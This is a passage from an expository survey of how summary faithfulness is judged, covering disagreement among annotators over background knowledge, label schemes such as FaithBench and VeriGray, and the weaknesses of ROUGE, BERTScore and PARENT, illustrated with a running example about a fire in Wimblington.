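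Here pₒ is the share of cases where the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree if each assigned labels at random, keeping their own proportion of each label. Suppose two annotators each accept 80 out of 100 names. By chance, both would accept 64 and both would reject 4, so pₑ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 88 names, kappa is 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63. If they agree on 80, kappa is about 0.38.

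Akani and colleagues got a kappa of about 0.38 when two annotators judged names in summaries of XSum articles. They suggest that sports stories caused the disagreement, because checking a name that the article lacked took a lot of outside knowledge. The sample had only ten articles, so the figure is very imprecise. Still, the disagreement was large enough to change the study's conclusion about the method it tested, which generates many summaries and picks one with as few names absent from the article as possible. The table gives the average percentage of names that each annotator considered correctly used.

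| | Ordinary summaries | Summaries picked by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 49.3% | 59.8% |
| Annotator 2 | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| After discussion | 48.7% | 61.7% |

Annotator 1 found that the method improved the summaries by ten percentage points, while annotator 2 found no difference. They disagreed mainly on the ordinary summaries, which should contain more names from outside the article, so annotator 2 was probably more willing to accept such names. After discussion, they settled on a view close to annotator 1's.

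Agreement on XSum is not always so low. Annotators for Cao and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 on names in XSum summaries, but they could look up what they didn't know and had a separate label for additions that were true.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Under the NIST guidelines, annotators were to imagine what a typical person would infer. Rashkin and colleagues (2023) also use an imagined person, the "generic hearer", in Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a widely used framework for judging whether a source supports a text. A statement passes if this hearer would accept it with "According to the source" put in front. Aharoni and colleagues gave their raters a similar test.

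Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise, and that guidelines often fail to specify how much outside knowledge they may use. Their main example is an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Annotators will find full support for this in the article only if they know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket.

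Two annotators who both know what the jacket means can still disagree about it, because they also have to guess whether the generic hearer knows. They can also agree just because they have similar backgrounds. Two golf fans would give the statement the same label, and so would two people who have never watched golf, but the two pairs would probably choose opposite labels. High agreement among a few similar annotators is therefore only weak evidence that other readers would agree with them about what counts as background knowledge.

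### Ambiguous cases in fact-checking benchmarks

Fact-checking benchmarks are collections of statements, each with a document and a label for whether the document supports it. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for doubtful labels in 14 of them. They began with a sample of 1,749 statements, after software had removed ones that were unclear on their own (because of an unexplained "it", for example). Four language models judged each statement. If a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks, two of the researchers read the case.

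The researchers read 344 cases in pairs. They found that the model was wrong in 68 and the benchmark's label was wrong in 117, which is 6.7% of the whole sample. They classed the other 159 (9.1% of the sample) as ambiguous. The pairs agreed on only 52.4% of the cases on their first reading, though the model had already disputed these cases.

About a fifth of the ambiguous cases (32) depended mainly on outside knowledge. In one from CNN/DM, an annotator has to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. But the researchers gave each case only one label, and their largest class, with 38% of the cases, was for documents with incomplete or indirect information. That class includes statements that give someone's full name when the document has only part of it. First names were among the most common additions in the XL-Sum references that Hasan and colleagues studied, so background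 knowledge was probably involved in more than 32 of the ambiguous cases.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced their sample. Within the sample, 9.1% is a minimum, since they didn't read cases where all four models agreed with the label.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the models that Seo and colleagues tested. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. On the ambiguous cases alone, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label such cases inconsistently. The way the cases were selected must also have lowered o1's score, because in every ambiguous case a model had given a well-argued answer that conflicted with the label,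 and o1 would often give the same answer. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the clear cases and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, which is better evidence of real ambiguity because neither model took part in the selection.

The wording of the rule also affects models' judgments. When the instructions said that a document need only strongly imply a statement, o1 accepted 27 of the 32 statements that depended on outside knowledge. It accepted 17 when it was told to use only the information in the document and was given nine worked examples.

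### Details that annotators let pass

Even a precise rule has little effect if annotators don't apply it to every detail. Most benchmarks have one human label per summary, and by the usual definition a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators instead approve a summary if most of it is supported.

To test this, they had five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then scored each summary by the minimum of its labels, which follows the strict definition, and by their mean. If one sentence out of three is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If annotators follow the strict definition, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate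 of the five models, and the results of a manual check.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Summaries labelled faithful in which all five models flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences that a person also found unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
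| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was because the models' own mistakes distort the minimum more. For example, if a model wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences, it will flag at least one in about 41% of five-sentence summaries that are entirely supported. Zhang and colleagues had 492 sentences labelled by hand and calculated that the models made too few mistakes to explain the pattern.

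HaluEval is weak evidence about annotators, however. In a comparison of benchmarks, Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, and the summaries it labels faithful are CNN/DM references. The dataset's builders trusted those references, so an unsupported sentence could be labeled faithful without anyone overlooking it.

The results for the other benchmarks don't show why annotators approved the unsupported sentences, because the label is the same whether an annotator missed an addition or noticed it and considered it a fair inference. Someone from Wimblington, for example, would consider "Cambridgeshire" a fair inference.

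XSum references have only one sentence, so there are no other sentences to average over. But in two further datasets, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences when they split them into separate claims. Studies that gave each XSum reference a single label may therefore have undercounted the unsupported ones.

### Labels for the grey area

If annotators can't agree whether a true addition is supported, one solution is to give it its own label. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues let annotators choose among four labels for a summary's content. "Consistent" and "unwanted" are for clear cases. "Benign" is for a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. "Questionable" is for content that some people would call a hallucination and others wouldn't.

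The 11 annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, labeled summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed about. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa but allows the number of annotators to vary. For the consistent and unwanted labels, alpha was 0.748. It fell to 0.679 when the researchers counted benign content as consistent, and to 0.58 when they also treated questionable content as a third category.

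Even these figures somewhat overstate agreement. The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements, and alpha for the first round was as low as 0 in some cases. In a pilot run, annotators who didn't follow European sports couldn't make sense of terms from those sports, and Bao and colleagues removed problem samples before the main study.

They take the drop in agreement as a sign that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels, but admit that agreement on the new labels is low. The definitions probably contribute to this. An annotator who chooses "benign" has to predict what a reader would welcome, and one who chooses "questionable" has to predict that other people would disagree. If every annotator chose "questionable", their agreement would contradict the label's definition.

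Changing which labels count as hallucinations can also reverse the ranking of two models. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a hallucination for two models from 2024.

| What counts as a hallucination | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 49.2% | 63.9% |
| Unwanted or questionable | 62.3% | 73.8% |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 83.6% | 78.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better by 15 percentage points if only unwanted content counts, but worse by five if benign additions count too.

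### VeriGray's decision tree

Ding and colleagues consider FaithBench's definitions too vague. For their own benchmark, VeriGray, they replaced the question of what a reader would accept with questions about evidence. In outline, an annotator takes one sentence of a summary and works through a decision tree:

1. Does the sentence state any facts? If not, it is No-Fact.
2. Does the document alone imply it? If so, it is Explicitly-Supported when the document contains an equivalent of everything in the sentence, and Implicitly-Supported otherwise.
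3. Do the document and world knowledge together imply it? If so, it is Out-Dependent.
4. Does the document imply that it is false? If so, it is Contradicting. If not, it is Fabricated.

Annotators use a further label, Ambiguous, when different readings of the same words lead to different answers. For example, one summary mentions a chemical plant's relocation "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

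Let D be the document, E world knowledge and s the sentence, and let ⊨ mean "implies". Then s is Out-Dependent if

D ⊭ s and (D ∪ E) ⊨ s

Knowledge of the language is not part of E, because nobody could read the document without it. Ding and colleagues also assume that D and E never conflict, which excludes cases like the essay about Confucius.

The summary of the golf article is Out-Dependent, because connecting the jacket with the Masters takes outside knowledge. Another article, about the Booker Prize shortlist, says that it is the prize's 46th year, and a summary calls the shortlist the 2014 one. The year is right, but to work it out a reader needs to know that the prize began in 1969, or a similar fact. FaithBench's annotators had unanimously labelled this sentence consistent, although "benign" seems to fit their definitions better. They may have known the year so well that they didn't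 notice it was missing from the article, or they may not have checked. Their agreement therefore did not show that the article contained the year.

VeriGray reuses FaithBench's articles and some of its summaries, and adds new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, and had to cite a reliable web page whenever they chose Out-Dependent. The document supported about 74% of the sentences, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 15% were Fabricated or Contradicting, 9% Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% Ambiguous.

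### Where "Cambridgeshire" falls

The article about the fire does not by itself imply that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, but a map confirms it, so the county is Out-Dependent. "Oxfordshire" is Fabricated, because the article doesn't rule it out and world knowledge doesn't support it.

The table compares this result with those from the other rules. Akani and colleagues give the verdict on "USA" themselves, and the other entries come from applying each published rule to the example.

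| Rule | "USA" (the article says New York) | "Cambridgeshire" (the article says Wimblington) |
|---|---|---|
| Piya and Beheshti | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Akani and colleagues | Inferable | Probably a hallucination |
| AIS | Supported | Depends on what the generic hearer knows |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or benign | Benign |
| Ding and colleagues | Out-Dependent | Out-Dependent |

The decision tree has annotators separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of the language, rather than decide whether New York is better known than Wimblington, but people can disagree about that distinction too. Ding and colleagues treat the meaning of the green jacket as world knowledge. A golf writer might regard "green jacket" as just another term for a Masters title, in which case the article supports the summary on its own.

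The journalist's whole sentence about the fire is harder to label than the county alone, because the article doesn't mention the investigation or the severe damage either. Annotators label the sentence Out-Dependent if they find a local news report that confirms both details, but Fabricated if that report is no longer online, even though the sentence and the article haven't changed.

Out-Dependent would also cover Paris as the venue of Katie Archibald's race, if the annotators could find a report of it. The label therefore doesn't separate facts that a knowledgeable reader could supply, such as the county, from news that was lost from the article.

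Ding and colleagues labelled only machine-written summaries. The share of Out-Dependent sentences would presumably be far above 9% in XSum references, because additions are so common there and most are probably true.

### Can programs recognise the middle category?

Ding and colleagues also tested how well automatic detectors could apply the labels. They began with the easier task of separating supported sentences from Fabricated and Contradicting ones, leaving out sentences with other labels. GPT-5 did best when it could search a collection of web pages, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unfaithful sentences) of 83.6%. It still missed 28% of the unfaithful sentences, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 79% and MiniCheck missed 74%.

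When the general-purpose language models had to choose among all the labels, they found only a small share of the Out-Dependent sentences and labelled most of the rest as supported. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models don't detect when they are using knowledge from their training. Someone who knows golf well might make the same mistake with the green jacket.

Search made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more accurate, but it didn't help the model find more of these sentences. The conditions were favourable, because the pages it searched were the ones that the annotators had saved as evidence. If a model classifies a statement as supported by the article, it doesn't need to search for support elsewhere.

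### Does a middle category settle the disagreement?

The decision tree settles part of the question, because annotators no longer have to guess what a typical reader knows. Two people should find it easier to agree on whether a web page confirms a fact than on whether a generic hearer has heard of Wimblington. However, Ding and colleagues don't report how often their two annotators agreed before reviewing each other's work, so we don't know whether the decision tree improves on FaithBench's figures.

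A third category also gives annotators a second judgment to disagree about. Instead of deciding only whether a sentence is supported, they must decide whether it needs outside knowledge and whether that knowledge confirms it. The Booker Prize and vanished news report examples show how each judgment can go wrong.

The category also leaves open whether true additions are acceptable. In VeriGray, 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or, rarely, Ambiguous. GPT-5's hallucination rate is 6% or 22%, depending on whether this second group counts as hallucinations. Ding and colleagues leave these sentences out when they calculate accuracy, and Seo and colleagues remove ambiguous cases from their cleaned benchmark. This makes the scores more reliable, but they don't measure how a detector treats a sentence like the journalist's.

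Recording the disagreement is still useful. If a dataset has only two labels, a user can't tell whether the annotators rejected a sentence because of "Cambridgeshire" or because of "Oxfordshire". With a separate label, the same annotations let a lawyer reject all the additions and a newspaper accept the confirmed ones. The labels can also reduce checking. GPT-5 with search could pass over 60% of the sentences as safe, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinations, so a human checker could concentrate on the rest.

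A fairly simple experiment could test whether the middle category also makes people agree. Two groups of annotators, all working alone, could label the same XSum references, one group with two labels and the other with three. Each group should include people who know the area around Wimblington and people who don't. If the category works as intended, the group with three labels should give "Cambridgeshire" the same label whether or not they already knew where Wimblington was.

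## What goes wrong when generated text is scored against the reference?

Annotators compare a summary with its source, so they need a rule about background knowledge. Reference-based metrics don't require such a rule because they compare the summary only with the reference. Any detail in the reference that the source doesn't support therefore counts as part of the correct answer.

### Three sentences about the fire

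For ROUGE-1, if m is the number of words that the generated summary shares with the reference, then:

precision = m / number of words in the generated summary

recall = m / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The journalist's 19-word sentence about the fire is "An investigation has begun into the cause of a fire which has severely damaged ...". The table gives the scores of three invented summaries of the article.

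| Generated summary | Status | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters fought a fire in Wimblington | Faithful | 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Firefighters fought a fire in Oxfordshire | False | 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Firefighters fought a fire in Cambridgeshire | True but unsupported | 4 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

As with the program's longer summary of the fire, only the right county raises the score. A system that replaced villages with guessed counties would therefore raise its score when it guessed correctly, without lowering it when it guessed wrong. In the study by Cao and colleagues, about half of the names BART added were true. If half of this system's guesses were right, it would average 0.28 on sentences like these, compared with 0.24 for a system that kept to the article.

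A false detail also lowers the score very little. If a system reproduced the journalist's whole sentence but wrote "Oxfordshire", it would match 18 of the 19 words and score 0.95.

Other versions of ROUGE have the same problem. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the correct guess raises the score from 0.09 to 0.17 because it also matches the pair "in Cambridgeshire". ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, and gives the same scores as ROUGE-1 here. BERTScore uses a language model to match words with similar meanings. It might even score the wrong county above the correct village, since "Oxfordshire" is probably closer to "Cambridgeshire" than "Wimblington" is.

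Lin's *ROUGE*, the paper that introduced these scores, shows why word order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". The summary "the gunman killed police" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score even though it reverses who died. ROUGE-L lowers the score to 0.5. Word matching can therefore miss not only false additions but also intrinsic hallucinations, which rearrange correct material.

More references would help in some cases, because Lin scores a summary against each one and keeps the highest score. Suppose a second writer had summarised the article as "Firefighters worked into the night to control a fire in Wimblington". The faithful summary would now score highest, at 0.59, but the other two would both score 0.47, so the scores would no longer distinguish the summary with the right county from the one with the wrong county. XSum has only one reference per article, so its scores depend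 on what one journalist chose to add.

ROUGE was not designed to measure faithfulness. Lin tested it on data from summarisation competitions from 2001 to 2003, in which judges estimated how much of a human-written summary's content each system covered. Like ROUGE, the judges compared summaries with a reference, so they would have counted an unsupported detail in the reference as content to cover.

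### Does a higher score mean a more faithful summary?

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgements of XSum summaries. They reported the absolute value of Spearman's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Score | Compares the summary with | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
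| ROUGE-1 | Reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 | Reference | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | Article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | Article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

The entailment score is a model's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary. It did much better than any metric that compares the summary with the reference. The question-answering metric also uses the article but did poorly, so using the article is not enough to make a metric work well.

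The low correlations with factuality are more surprising, because Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references were true, and resemblance to a true reference might be expected to indicate truth. But a summary can share most of its words with a true sentence and still get the main fact wrong. For the article about the London mayoral nomination, one system's summary called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith and said that he was the leader of the party UKIP and had won the election itself. Its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 (papers often multiply the score by 100), well above the system's average of 30.0. However, the highest score for this article, 66.7, went to a summary that correctly said Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election.

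For each of their 500 articles, Maynez and colleagues then chose the summary with the highest entailment score from the four systems' outputs. They also tried an entailment model that they had trained further on their annotators' labels.

| Summaries used | ROUGE-1 | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| All from BERTS2S, the best single system | 38.4 | 26.9% |
| Chosen by entailment | 35.9 | 31.5% |
| Chosen by entailment after further training | 37.3 | 31.7% |

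A developer who looked only at ROUGE would reject both methods of choosing, although both produced more faithful summaries. But faithful summaries don't necessarily score worse. As Maynez and colleagues point out, three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S, so any method that sometimes chose their summaries would probably lower the average. Choosing by entailment did better on both measures than choosing at random, which would have given a ROUGE-1 score of about 32.9 and made about 23% of the summaries faithful. The further training recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE points without making the summaries less faithful.

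### When the scores are close

Researchers often use ROUGE to compare systems whose scores differ only slightly. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* reports that the best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements in such cases is near zero.

A small gain in ROUGE can mean little. Dong and colleagues, for example, added facts about places from Wikidata to the XSum articles before training a summarisation model, hoping that the model would learn to use them. ROUGE-1 rose from 43.67 to 44.83, but it also rose to 44.40 when they added random words instead, so at least three-fifths of the apparent benefit did not come from the facts.

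ROUGE scores can also fail to rise when a summary improves. When Dong and colleagues used their database of facts to correct the names in generated summaries, ROUGE-1 went from 45.14 to 45.09. Annotators preferred the new name in 26.7% of cases and the old one in 22.3%. Dong and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, though it amounts to only about 13 of 288 judgements. One reason ROUGE didn't rise is that the system inserted each name in a standard form. If it wrote "United States of America" where the journalist had written "US", the summary lost points even though the name was correct.

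Dong and colleagues' own measure avoids this by matching Wikidata entries instead of words, but it still treats the reference as the only right answer. If the reference has "Manhattan" and the system changes it to "New York City", the measure counts an error, even though both are true.

### References that raters trusted less than the systems

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* measured the quality of the references and then checked whether it affected the scores. It used 100 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum, with summaries from ten large language models and two smaller models trained for summarisation. Some of the large models summarised the articles both with and without five examples to imitate. Three crowd workers judged each generated summary and each original reference as faithful or not, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

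The CNN/DM references averaged 0.84 for faithfulness, lower than 14 of the 18 model settings (a setting is one model with or without examples). The XSum references averaged 0.37, lower than 16 of 17 settings. These were the leading models of 2022 and are long out of date, but researchers still use the same references.

To compare the metrics with the ratings, the researchers averaged each setting's scores and calculated Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of settings and checks whether the metric and the raters put them in the same order:

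τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The table compares the raters' opinion of the references with the results for ROUGE-L.

| Dataset and quality | Rating of the references | Kendall's tau for ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, faithfulness | 0.84 out of 1 | 0.54 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.37 out of 1 | −0.27 |
| CNN/DM, coherence | 3.20 out of 5 | 0.48 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 out of 5 | 0.71 |
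| CNN/DM, relevance | 3.94 out of 5 | 0.72 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 out of 5 | 0.30 |

For each quality, ROUGE-L agreed better with the raters on the dataset whose references they had rated higher. The other four metrics showed the same pattern, except that BLEURT did about equally well on coherence in both datasets. The researchers conclude that reference-based metrics are most useful for judging qualities that the references have. Two datasets are too few to establish a general rule, but the conclusion makes sense, because resemblance to an unfaithful text isn't evidence that a summary is faithful.

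A tau of −0.27 means that in almost two-thirds of pairs of settings, the one with the higher ROUGE-L score was the one raters judged less faithful. With only 17 settings, a tau this far from zero could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE-L did not help identify the more faithful systems than that it reliably favoured the less faithful ones.

ROUGE-L might, however, favour PEGASUS and BRIO, the two models trained on the datasets, because they had learned to write like the references. Their faithfulness on XSum averaged 0.57 and 0.58, while the best large model reached 0.97 without examples and 0.77 when given five XSum references. A model that imitates BBC introductions will share more words with them, but it may also add facts, as their writers tend to. On CNN/DM, ROUGE-L ranked the trained models above large models that people considered at least as good. It was more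 dependable among the large models alone, where a difference of more than 0.05 usually corresponded to a better human rating.

### New references from freelance writers

The researchers then used their freelance writers' summaries as the references. They had chosen six writers for the quality of their trial summaries. Three of the six summarised each of 50 articles per dataset, in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers rated a sample of 100 of these summaries at 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance.

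ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum became "much more positive" with the freelancers' summaries as references. The paper shows this in a graph but gives no coefficient, and describes the work as an initial study. But the summaries under test and their human ratings were the same, so the improvement must have come from the references.

The freelancers were not necessarily better or more careful writers than the journalists. For XSum, they received the complete articles, including the opening sentences that the dataset removes, so they could read facts such as the venue of Katie Archibald's race. If the raters also had the complete articles, some of the rise in faithfulness came from restoring those sentences.

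The new references also did not provide a single standard of quality. Six annotators compared the freelancers' summaries with summaries of similar length by Instruct Davinci, the best model in the study. Overall, they preferred the two equally often, and they judged the human summary more informative 51.1% of the time. But individual annotators had different preferences, and agreement between them was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.07). One annotator, who had written summaries for the project in a heavily reworded style, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though these copied much more from the articles.

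The passages the freelancers copied from the article averaged about two words, and the model's averaged about 12. If one freelancer's summary is the reference, a word-matching metric may give the model's equally good summary a lower score just because it keeps the article's wording.

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* repeated the exercise more cheaply, using references written by two large language models. It recalculated the correlations using human ratings from the benchmarking study and other sources. The table shows Kendall's tau for XSum.

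| References written by | ROUGE-L and relevance | BERTScore and relevance | ROUGE-L and coherence | BERTScore and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

With the new references, the metrics measured relevance much better but coherence worse. This fits the earlier pattern, in which raters scored XSum's references highly only for coherence. The journalists' introductions may be well written but still poorly reflect the content of the rest of the article.

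A reference written by a model can also favour related models, whose summaries may resemble the reference for reasons unrelated to quality. To reduce this effect, the study averaged the scores from the two sets of references.

### PARENT: counting the source as well as the reference

Another solution is to keep the imperfect references but give less weight to the parts that the source doesn't support. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, developed PARENT, a metric that does this for text generated from tables. They tested it mainly on WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with text from their Wikipedia biographies. Three crowd workers checked each reference in a sample, and by majority vote 62% contained information that could not be inferred from the table. Agreement was only fair (Fleiss's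 kappa = 0.30) because the workers sometimes had different views of what a reader could infer.

One of the tables describes a musician:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle, Washington |
| Died | July 14, 2005 (aged 39), Skokie, Illinois |
| Occupation | Drummer |
| Instruments | Drums |

The reference gives the name and dates and adds that Dahlquist was a drummer "in the Seattle band Silkworm". The band isn't in the source table. Dhingra and colleagues compare three possible outputs that all begin with the name, the dates and "was a drummer". BLEU, in the table below, is a word-matching metric from machine translation.

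| The sentence continues | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" (false) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nothing more | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" (correct) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first, partly because it shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. ROUGE ranks the most informative correct sentence last. Only PARENT ranks the three sentences sensibly.

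PARENT first gives each word or short sequence of words, g, a weight, w(g), that estimates how well the table supports it. In the simpler of two versions, w(g) is the share of the words in g that occur anywhere in the table. "Seattle" has a weight of 1, "Silkworm" has 0 and "Seattle band" has 0.5.

Let G be the generated text, R the reference and T the table. Precision is the average credit for the sequences in G:

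Eₚ = average over g in G of [p(g) + (1 − p(g)) × w(g)]

Here p(g) is 1 if the reference contains g and 0 if it doesn't (with an adjustment for repetition). A sequence therefore gets full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise gets credit according to how well the table supports it. "Washington" gets full credit even though it isn't in the reference, while "Grateful" gets none.

Recall has two parts. The first is the share of the reference that the generated text covers, with each sequence counted according to its weight:

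Eᵣ(R) = Σ w(g) for g in both R and G / Σ w(g) for all g in R

"Silkworm" has no weight, so a system loses nothing by leaving it out. The second part measures how much of the table the text covers. If the table has K entries, r₁ to r_K, then

Eᵣ(T) = (1/K) × Σₖ LCS(rₖ, G) / length of rₖ

where LCS is the number of words in the longest series that occurs in the same order in both. This part favours the sentence with the birthplace. The two parts are combined, and PARENT is the F1 score of the result:

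Eᵣ = Eᵣ(R)^(1−λ) × Eᵣ(T)^λ

PARENT = 2EₚEᵣ / (Eₚ + Eᵣ)

The setting λ controls how much weight the table gets relative to the reference. By default, λ is higher when the reference covers less of the table. PARENT computes precision, and recall against the reference, as geometric means of the scores for sequences of one to four words.

Comparing single words is enough to show the effect. The false sentence matches 14 of the reference's 16 words, more than either of the others, but only ten of those 16 words occur in the table. The sentence with the birthplace has all ten, while the false sentence and the short one each have nine. The false sentence also has the lowest precision, because three of its 17 words get no credit.

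### How well PARENT works

Dhingra and colleagues had about 500 crowd workers make 8,800 comparisons between descriptions of 1,100 WikiBio tables. They then measured how well each metric correlated with the resulting ranking, first for four very different systems and then for 13 versions of the best one.

| Metric | Different systems | Versions of one system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
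| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with the table as an extra reference | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| PARENT | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

ROUGE's correlation averaged near zero across two very different results. It was moderately useful for comparing different kinds of system, but a developer who used it to adjust the best system would probably have made that system worse. When Dhingra and colleagues removed the support weights from PARENT, its average correlation fell to 0.168, so the weights account for most of its advantage over ROUGE. On WebNLG, whose references people wrote specifically to describe the data, ROUGE averaged 0.719 and the better version of PARENT averaged 0.846. This much smaller gap suggests that ROUGE's main problem on WikiBio was the references.

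PARENT's scores match the crowd workers' judgments well partly because the workers were told to apply the strict view, counting extra information against a description "even if it is true/valuable information". The scores might not match as well for readers who wanted extra information, such as the name of Dahlquist's band.

Removing unfaithful references would not have fully solved the problem, because a completely faithful reference can still omit too much to be a good standard. When Dhingra and colleagues used only WikiBio references that the table fully supported, BLEU's correlation for versions of one system was at its lowest. Those references left out much of the table, so BLEU gave lower scores to systems that correctly included more.

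PARENT also gives full credit for any match with the reference, whether or not the table supports it, because Dhingra and colleagues considered it unlikely that a system would produce "Silkworm" without finding it in the table. That assumption was reasonable for models trained only on WikiBio, but a model trained on much of the web may well produce the name of Dahlquist's band even when the table omits it.

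The assumption matters for the fire summaries too. If the article replaces the table and only single words count, "Wimblington" gets credit for being in the article and "Cambridgeshire" for being in the reference. The summaries with these words have equal precision (5/6), ahead of the one with "Oxfordshire" (4/6), and all three have the same recall against the reference. PARENT would score the true addition above the false one by a similar margin to ROUGE-1, but unlike ROUGE-1, it would not rank the true addition above the faithful summary. This might satisfy someone who takes the tolerant view. A later variant, PARENT-T, is more suitable for the strict view. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that it calculates both precision and recall from the table alone.

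Neither version is reliable for single sentences. Dhingra and colleagues checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the description a crowd worker preferred. The best version of PARENT did so in about 60% of cases, compared with 55.6% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Matching words against the source also works better for tables than for articles. A table contains few words besides its facts, whereas a long article contains most common words and many names, so finding a word there is weak evidence that the article supports the sentence.

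### What references still measure

References are most useful for checking whether a summary covers the right content. "There was a fire" is faithful to the Wimblington article and would pass a test of support alone, but it gives readers almost no information, and its ROUGE-1 recall is only 2/19. Maynez and colleagues warn that systems could easily exploit an entailment score, since an article always entails its own first sentence, and recommend using it together with a reference-based score such as ROUGE.

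The human ratings support this use for some datasets. On CNN/DM, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 with relevance, meaning it agreed with the raters about 86% of the time on which of two settings was better. But coverage is only as good a standard as the reference it is measured against. Only six of the 19 words in the fire reference occur in the article: "into", "the", "fire", "in" and "a" (twice). A summary with high recall would have to mention an investigation and a factory, though no one could learn about either from the article.

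Most summarisation papers at the field's main conference in 2024 still reported at least one reference-based score, usually ROUGE. In 2025, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* used BERTScore to compare 19 small models on 2,000 articles, scoring their summaries against the model-written references described above.

One of its examples shows why better references are not enough. For a BBC report of a football match between Manchester City and Manchester United, a three-billion-parameter model's summary, which the study rates as comparable in quality to a large model's, got a BERTScore of 70.1. A much smaller model's summary got 66.6, although it falsely described Phil Foden as scoring twice in the last minute. The reference mentions Foden's two goals, so most of the false sentence matches it. The study uses a separate program, not BERTScore, to check each summary against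 the article for such errors.

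## Does checking against the source instead solve the problem?

Source-based metrics ignore the reference, so a system gains nothing by guessing which county a BBC journalist added. But researchers can also use these metrics to score the journalist's sentence, and human references often score lower than machine-written summaries. Some researchers have concluded that people now hallucinate more than language models do.

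### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). To score a summary, a researcher enters the article as the first text and the summary as the second, then uses either the probability of entailment or the most probable label as the score.

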